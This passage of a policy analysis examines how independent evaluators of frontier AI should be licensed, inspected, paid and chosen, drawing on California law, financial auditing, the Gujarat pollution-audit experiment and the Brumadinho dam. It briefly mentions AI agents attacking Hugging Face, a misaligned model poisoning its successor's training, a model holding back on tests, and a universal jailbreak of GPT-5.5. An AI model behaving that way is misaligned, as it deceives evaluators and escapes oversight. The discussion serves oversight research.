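- The auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as one by itself.
- It may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design or operate.
- Staff may not seek or negotiate a job with the developer while they are working on its audit.
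- Nobody may join the audit team within 12 months of holding a post at the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The team must collectively have the skills that the audit needs.
- The auditor must keep the evidence for its results for at least ten years.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, they can start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends. Auditors who hope to work at a frontier developer, where the pay is often much higher, have a reason to be agreeable during the audit.

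The auditor's report must describe its results, the evidence for them and ways to fix any deficiencies. It must also list matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access. This is useful because it shows readers what a favourable result does not cover. But the auditor only has to give the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

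Licensed accountants can qualify more easily. If they follow their profession's own standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence, and also its rules on the contents of reports if their reports cover the required subjects. Accountants know a lot about controls and evidence, and they may be the best people available to check whether staff answered alerts on time. The California Board of Accountancy, which investigates violations by accountants, has much less basis for deciding whether an accountant was competent to judge a bioweapons safeguard.

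For other auditors, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct, and may remove an offender from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct. It does not require the agency to inspect any auditor's work without a complaint, a weakness it shares with New York City's hiring law.

The definition of a covered audit leaves a larger gap. A covered audit is an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". An auditor checking that a developer follows its safety framework, as California's SB 53 requires, would have to register. An evaluator who only judges whether a developer is right to call its risk "very low" would probably not have to, although that job takes more expertise and leaves more room for favouritism.

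#### SB 813: designation

SB 813 comes closer to covering risk review. An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The Government Operations Agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. As in Illinois, those companies may pay for the work. Under SB 813 they may pay market rates, but the payment may not depend on the results.

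The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, taking into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failure to follow standards, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Every year, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding and governance. It does not have to submit its assessments for inspection, so officials could miss an IVO that describes excellent methods but applies them badly.

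Working groups that include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts will help write the criteria. The companies know the systems best, but they will be the IVOs' customers and subjects, so they have little reason to ask for evaluators who are hard to satisfy.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The framework is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, so no developer has to hire an IVO. The main incentive to hire one is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

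An early version of the bill would have let approved bodies certify models. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. A developer could therefore have gained considerable legal protection by finding a lenient certifier. The final wording lets a court consider how good the audit was. This is the better rule, though it gives developers less reason to commission an audit.

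#### The executive order and the November recommendations

*Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which Newsom issued nine days after signing the laws, requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028. The agency must also open the registry by December 1, 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditing still starts in 2029, so for about a year auditors will be able to register but won't have to.

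The order also asked for advice on whether large developers should have to host IVOs on site, and whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The agency consulted four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later.

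The agency would make the voluntary system compulsory. Under the main proposal, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports, and would consider assigning evaluators to developers itself.

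Sending unredacted findings to the state would fix a defect in AB 1405, since officials cannot judge work they never see. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also shows concern that audits should be accurate risk assessments and not "regulatory theater". Licensing IVOs would help with that only if someone examined their work afterwards.

None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

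### Standards from the evaluators themselves

California's agency has to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and evaluators have started to supply some. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and the nonprofit Transluce, has drafted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for an outside evaluation.

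In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff.

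Regulators could adopt most of this, but it mainly describes the conditions an evaluator needs to do good work. An evaluator with complete editorial control and full access could still run a model too few times to discover what it can do. Evaluators find it easier to agree on what developers should give them than on which of their colleagues are good enough. To judge which evaluators are good enough, a regulator needs to look at their finished reviews.

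Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality. The accounting profession once relied on a similar system, in which large firms reviewed each other. In January 2002, Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, about a month after Enron went bankrupt in a major accounting fraud. Competing evaluators may be harsher on each other, particularly if they publish their criticisms, but in a small field they will often be each other's future partners or employers.

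### Inspecting the auditors: the PCAOB

After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced the accounting profession's own reviews of public-company audits with inspections by an outside body. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 of these companies every year, and most of the others at least once every three years.

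Inspectors choose particular audits, mainly ones where they expect trouble. They read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They ask whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion at the time it signed, so an audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts turn out to be correct. PCAOB staff report the following shares of inspected audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence:

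| Inspection year | Share of inspected audits |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

These figures overstate the failure rate among all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. They are still sobering, because the firms had licences, professional exams and detailed standards, and expected to be inspected. Without inspections, the public would have known very little about the failures.

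There is also some evidence that inspection improves the work. Some countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors visit their accounting firms, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. He found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report material weaknesses in its controls.

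An AI inspector could use almost the same method. Catastrophes are rare, so a regulator cannot grade an evaluator by waiting to see whether its predictions come true, but it can inspect the evaluator's file. Suppose an evaluator agreed that a model's cyber risk was low, and its file contains one week of tests, a single attempt at each task, and no record of anyone trying better tools. An inspector could call that review deficient whether or not the model ever harmed anyone. If six developers each issued two reports a year, there would be only 12 reviews, and a small office could read them all.

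The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from audit work and cancel a firm's registration. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, went to KPMG's Dutch firm after widespread cheating on internal training tests. Inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG's American firm hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, then revised some of its working papers. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI inspectorate would need its own rules about staff who leave, because it would recruit from the same few specialists as the evaluators and developers.

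Political support is less certain. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, as part of a large budget bill. The provision was dropped after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new board. Fees from companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB, so it does not depend on Congress for its annual budget. But the SEC approves that budget and appoints the board, so a change of government can change how thorough the PCAOB's inspections are. An AI inspectorate inside the Commerce Department would be at least as exposed to political change.

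### A qualified certifier that missed a fraud

An evaluator can also satisfy its own inspectors and still miss a serious problem. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants that needed approval from a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a national government and paid by the manufacturer. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large and reputable German firm. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, announcing every visit in advance. In March 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

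TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, which was its job, but never inspected business records or tested the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued the certifier, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all the necessary steps when they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide whether certifiers were liable to patients, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany. French courts disagreed with one another. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court revived the claims in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent in 2021.

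EU legislators changed the rules without waiting for the courts to agree. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, certifiers must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

For AI, the closest parallel to PIP would be a developer that gives the evaluator one version of a model and deploys another, or that clears its alert backlog the week before the evaluator arrives. An evaluator could catch the first by comparing the model it tested with the one in use, and the second by demanding logs from past dates chosen at random. These are modest powers, but neither California law expressly grants them. After PIP, drafters should write them into the statute, because a court may decide that an evaluator with no reason for suspicion had no duty to look.

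O'Shaughnessy warned that organisations assessed under a legal requirement tend to do the minimum needed to comply. Their assessors tend to do the same. TÜV Rheinland, for example, did roughly the minimum for a decade.

### Would strict licensing leave too few evaluators?

Europe's response to PIP also supports the main objection to strict licensing. The new regulation made certifiers qualify again under tougher rules, and many did not requalify. By October 2022 the whole EU had 36 certifiers, which had received more than 8,000 applications from manufacturers and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Legislators feared that hospitals would run short of safe devices, so in 2023 they extended the deadlines for existing products, in some cases to the end of 2028, which delayed the protection that strict qualification was meant to provide.

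A similar shortage in AI would leave Illinois developers in breach and delay the start of the FRONTIER Act's assessments.

The field is certainly small. More than 200 people signed the September letter, including researchers who do not evaluate models for a living. The people who write the rules come from the same circle. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

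Cost also limits who can do this work. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI gave METR the credits, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A new evaluator without a developer's help would struggle to pay for such an investigation, and the tools it could buy might share the weaknesses it was looking for.

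But a narrow regime does not need many people. Suppose a law covers six developers that each publish two reports a year, and each review takes ten specialists three months. That is 360 months of work a year, or 30 people working full time. Even if the true figure were three times higher, the field could supply enough people if governments and philanthropists wanted to expand it. Shortages in particular specialisms are harder to fix. If only a handful of virologists understand language models and have no ties to a developer, every biology review will have to draw on the same few people.

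Strict rules can also remove people who do worse work. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing American public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that these firms had done lower-quality work than the ones that stayed. Large accounting firms could take over their clients, but AI has no similar group of large evaluators. Some of its most capable evaluators are small nonprofits and university groups, which might be the first to give up on an expensive application.

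A regulator can reduce the problem by licensing evaluators for particular subjects. A biosecurity group could then qualify without employing anyone who understands network intrusion. A lead evaluator would assemble the team and sign the review. New applicants could get provisional licences, and an inspector would read all of their early reviews. This would shift some of the burden from the application to inspection, which seems right in a field where officials have few past reviews to judge an applicant by.

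California's agency recommends funding a public cloud service, CalCompute, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors. If evaluators could use it, they would depend less on computing credits from the companies they examine.

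## Protecting independence: who chooses and pays the evaluator

A skilled evaluator can still write a soft review if a critical one would hurt its own interests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The fear of losing access puts pressure on evaluators even when they take no money.

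### The ties that can bend a judgement

| Tie | How it can soften a review | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The developer may not rehire a harsh reviewer | No payment that depends on the result; a cap on income from one client; someone else pays |
| Equity | A bad review could lower the value of the reviewer's own shares | No shares in the developer; disclosure of indirect holdings |
| Consulting | The evaluator has other income to lose, or has to judge its own advice | No advisory work for a company under review |
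| Free computing credits | The developer can withdraw something the evaluator cannot afford | Disclosure; credits from a public or pooled source |
| Hope of a job | Staff avoid offending a likely employer | A cooling-off period before and after the review |
| Fear of losing access | Without the next model, the evaluator has nothing to evaluate | A right of access that the developer cannot withdraw |
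| Personal closeness | People hesitate to accuse friends and former colleagues | Recusal, rotation, a second reviewer without the tie |

Most of these rules come from financial auditing, and some fit AI badly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its fees equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, exceeding either limit even though it worked for the whole industry. The evaluator could take clients outside frontier AI, or the regulator could set a higher limit.

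Equity is also a problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models best used to work for a developer and still own shares in it. They often can't sell those shares quickly because the company is private. Illinois bans financial interests outright. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly, but let other team members hold them if they disclose them. They would also let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors. This approach keeps useful people in the field. But if a disclosure shows that a review's biology section depends on someone with $2 million of the developer's stock, readers know to be suspicious without knowing how much to discount the conclusion.

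The prospect of a job with a developer may be the hardest conflict of interest to remove. California's ban on job talks between auditors and developers ends with the audit. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, has written that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Barring evaluators from joining a developer for two years would protect the independence of reviews, but it would also make a badly paid job less attractive to the people the field most needs.

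Developers also control which of their own staff speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

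### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The scheme had many of the protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. Each team could audit at most 15 plants, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

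The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system:

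- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

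Near the end, the same colleges made surprise checks at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

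Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour and the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms. This within-firm comparison is less certain when the researchers use the repeat readings to adjust for real differences in emissions. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

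About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which sounds broader than the paper's finding.

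The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but under 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when a central fund pays them. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets their fee fall below the cost of the work, they will skip the work.

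Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programmes, attributes the reform partly to local conditions. Courts had long supervised pollution control in the state, and regulators, industry and auditors broadly agreed that the old system had failed.

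### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Suppose there were six AI developers and four qualified evaluators. If officials assigned an evaluator at random to each six-monthly report, each evaluator would review the same developer about once every two years. Evaluators would no longer win business by being lenient, but they would still have reasons to stay on good terms with companies they were certain to review again.

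Another engineer can repeat a pollution auditor's measurements the following week, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability that a model helps to cause a catastrophe in this way. An AI regulator could still copy the surprise checks used on pollution auditors for the measurable parts of a review. A second team could rerun a sample of the capability tests, or pull 50 safety alerts from the logs and check how staff handled them. But the regulator should not pay evaluators for agreeing with the second team about the overall level of risk, because they would learn to guess what that team was going to say.

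Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators should assign auditors for more than a year at a time where start-up costs are large. Learning an AI developer's systems takes much longer than visiting a textile plant, so a term of two or three years seems reasonable for AI evaluators, with no immediate reappointment.

One possible advantage of a small market is that its few well-known auditors have valuable reputations to protect. But Duflo and colleagues think recent American history shows that reputation alone is not enough. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for example, was one of five firms that dominated the auditing of large American companies.

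### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron, an energy trading company, paid its auditor, Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work.

In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive. According to an email written after the meeting, fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client. The following month, it took Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert, off Enron matters. Bass had objected to some of Enron's transactions, and Enron had complained about him.

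In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

Even without any consulting work, Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose by upsetting Enron, almost as much as it earned from consulting. Accounts of the case often focus on the consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also stresses them, and rightly concludes that financial dependence undermines oversight.

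### Did the Sarbanes-Oxley rules work?

Besides creating the PCAOB to inspect auditors, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tried to weaken the ties between auditors and the companies they audit:

- **Banned services.** An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems, run its internal audit or do several other kinds of work for it.
- **Partner rotation.** The partner who leads an audit must hand over after five years, though the firm can stay.
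- **Cooling-off.** A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- **Appointment.** A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts it checks.

Congress let companies continue to choose and pay their own auditors. It also did not require them to change audit firms periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule.

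The evidence on these rules is mixed. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their accounts before the act. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for systems design or internal audit, two of the services Congress later banned. But corrections were more common where companies bought other, unspecified services from their auditors. Banning consulting is still sensible because it removes an obvious motive and has few drawbacks, but it is unlikely to transform the quality of reviews.

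Rotating audit partners looks like a weaker safeguard. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) used the PCAOB's data and found no evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little sign that a new partner improves them. Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans (2017) were more positive, finding that companies discovered and announced more errors after a new partner took over. Rotation would be more burdensome in AI because a new reviewer may need months to understand a developer. Its benefits there are just as uncertain.

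Most of the evidence for cooling-off periods comes from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams (2004) found signs of more aggressive accounting at companies that employed former partners of their audit firm as officers or directors.

The case for having independent directors make the appointment is stronger. Using data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal (2003) found that companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss an auditor for warning that the company might fail. But directors may not control the appointment in practice, even when the rules give them that power. When Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright (2010) interviewed experienced auditors after the act, many said that management still had the main influence over hiring and firing them.

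An AI law could give the choice of evaluator to a developer's independent directors, or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would be better than leaving it to the chief executive. But directors also have a duty to the company, and they may own shares in it.

### The Brumadinho dam

Safety engineers face the same pressures as accountants. In September 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared that a dam holding mining waste at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, was stable. Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, owned the mine and had hired TÜV SÜD. The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, and killed 270 people.

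A panel of engineers commissioned by Vale's lawyers concluded in December 2019 that the dam failed through liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. TÜV SÜD had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against that kind of failure. A factor of 1.0 is the point of collapse, and outside experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In 2022 Brazil's comptroller general fined Vale about 86 million reais after finding that it had obstructed the mining regulator, partly by submitting a favourable declaration for a dam that should have received an unfavourable one. Vale disagreed with the decision.

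TÜV SÜD's reasons for signing are less certain. In a May 2018 email, TÜV SÜD engineer Makoto Namba predicted that the dam would not pass and that Vale would ask whether the firm was going to sign anyway. After the collapse, he told police that a Vale manager had asked him this and that he took it as a threat to the firm's contract. Prosecutors allege that another consultancy, Tractebel, had refused to certify the dam, and that Vale then turned to TÜV SÜD and rewarded it with more work. In January 2020 they charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

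If the prosecutors are right about Tractebel, Vale was looking for an evaluator that would give it the verdict it wanted, and the public had no way to know. American companies listed on a stock exchange must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule would suit AI. The developer would have to announce promptly if an evaluator resigned, lost its contract or refused to finish a review, and the evaluator could publish its own account.

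The form of the certificate probably added to the pressure, since TÜV SÜD had to either sign or refuse. An evaluator who can publish "the safety factor is 1.09, and we would want 1.3" can disagree without refusing outright.

### Who pays

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Money is available and grows with the work | The evaluator needs to keep the client happy |
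| An industry pool | No single developer controls an evaluator's income | Developers can jointly starve the pool, unless a law sets the payments |
| Government | No commercial tie to developers | Budget cuts, political pressure and lower salaries |
| Philanthropy | Can start quickly, before any law | Donors have views of their own and may leave |

Koivula and Tlaie propose an industry fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the evaluators. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They drew inspiration from an association that more than 20 businessmen founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865.

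TÜV SÜD traces its history to that association. The original inspectors worked for boiler owners collectively, and no single owner could switch to a more lenient inspector. More than 150 years later, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian engineers were working for a single client that could hire a more lenient firm.

The AI pool could be small. At $500,000 each, including computing and overheads, the 30 full-time specialists estimated earlier would cost $15 million a year, or $2.5 million from each of six developers. The law should make the payments compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked a review could stop contributing.

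Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That should work for ordinary harms, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer that has promised to cover $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, but they want urgent research on the alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

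### Who chooses

Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. Developers that shop for a favorable evaluator can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four equally competent evaluators would put a model's annual risk of contributing to a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 2%. A developer that can guess their views from past work will hire the first. The public then reads an honest review that gives 0.1%, when the median of the four estimates is 0.4%. A rule against financial interests would not prevent this.

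Caroline Siegel-Singh compares AI evaluation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. But if developers still chose their evaluators, they could still shop for the evaluation they wanted.

A regulator could choose the evaluator instead. It could match a biology-heavy review with a team that knows biology, which a simple lottery might not do. But a government could also pick a lenient evaluator for a national champion it wanted to succeed, or a hostile one for a company whose politics it disliked.

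Anthropic suggests in its June proposals that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that an agency could treat the use of an evaluator who was not "sufficiently disinterested or qualified" as a violation, and block the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer had fixed the problem. That would give developers a strong reason to avoid a doubtful evaluator. Both ideas are only options. The proposal would firmly require the developer to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in it and no major conflicts among the people doing the review.

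A workable law could combine these ideas. Officials would keep a list of qualified teams for each subject and remove any with a conflict of interest. They would then choose the lead evaluator by lot for a term of two or three years, at a price fixed in advance. The developer could object to a particular evaluator for a stated reason, and an independent official would rule on the objection. The developer could also hire any number of other evaluators, but they would not replace the assigned one.

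Even this would offer limited protection if there were very few evaluators. For example, if only two teams could review a biology section, the developer would know who they were and could try to win favor with both.

### How today's evaluators are paid

No such system exists yet. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it does not settle who should pay. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies, and a lack of uniform rules. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluation organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers.

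METR takes no payment from developers, for its assessments or anything else. It lists its donors, who include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

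METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes wrote in an earlier post that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. This was a good change because an employee's wealth may be mostly in the company's shares, so under the old rule METR could have depended indirectly on the success of the companies it was judging.

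The largest material tie left is free use of developers' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Barnes listed free access, including for research unconnected to any evaluation, among METR's conflicting incentives. METR could now afford to pay for some of this. The $400,000 of credits it used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face is about 0.6% of what it raised in those six months. It would be worth paying at least for formal reviews, so that no developer subsidises a judgement about itself.

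Personal ties are harder to remove. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Friends at a developer might make a reviewer too gentle, while donors who already fear AI might welcome an alarming report. METR says that if it cannot remove a conflict, it discloses it in the assessment concerned, so readers can consider the conflict when they judge the argument.

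METR has thus dealt with fees better than most evaluators, but its solution would be hard to copy. A new evaluator cannot count on raising $71 million, and a law should not depend on donors being willing to pay for a public duty every year. Even with its funding, METR still needs the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model, read internal logs or interview the staff who run the monitoring system.

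## Agreeing what the evaluator may see and publish

An evaluator with no legal right of access has to negotiate access, and the contract largely determines which conclusions the review can support. For example, an evaluator who never sees the monitoring logs can write a careful, honest review without knowing whether the monitoring works.

### What a review loses when access is missing

For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key staff. Existing materials are the hardest to replace, because staff usually wrote them for their own use, not to persuade a reviewer. An evaluator who sees only the public documents can judge whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the company left out evidence against it.

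The evaluator also needs access to earlier versions of the model. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by poisoning the training of its successor, and because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

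The depth of access also affects what an evaluator can conclude. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. White-box access lets her examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls somewhere between. A black-box tester can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if the model fails, she can't easily tell whether it lacked the ability or was holding back.

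Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards in general) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version of the safeguards worked.

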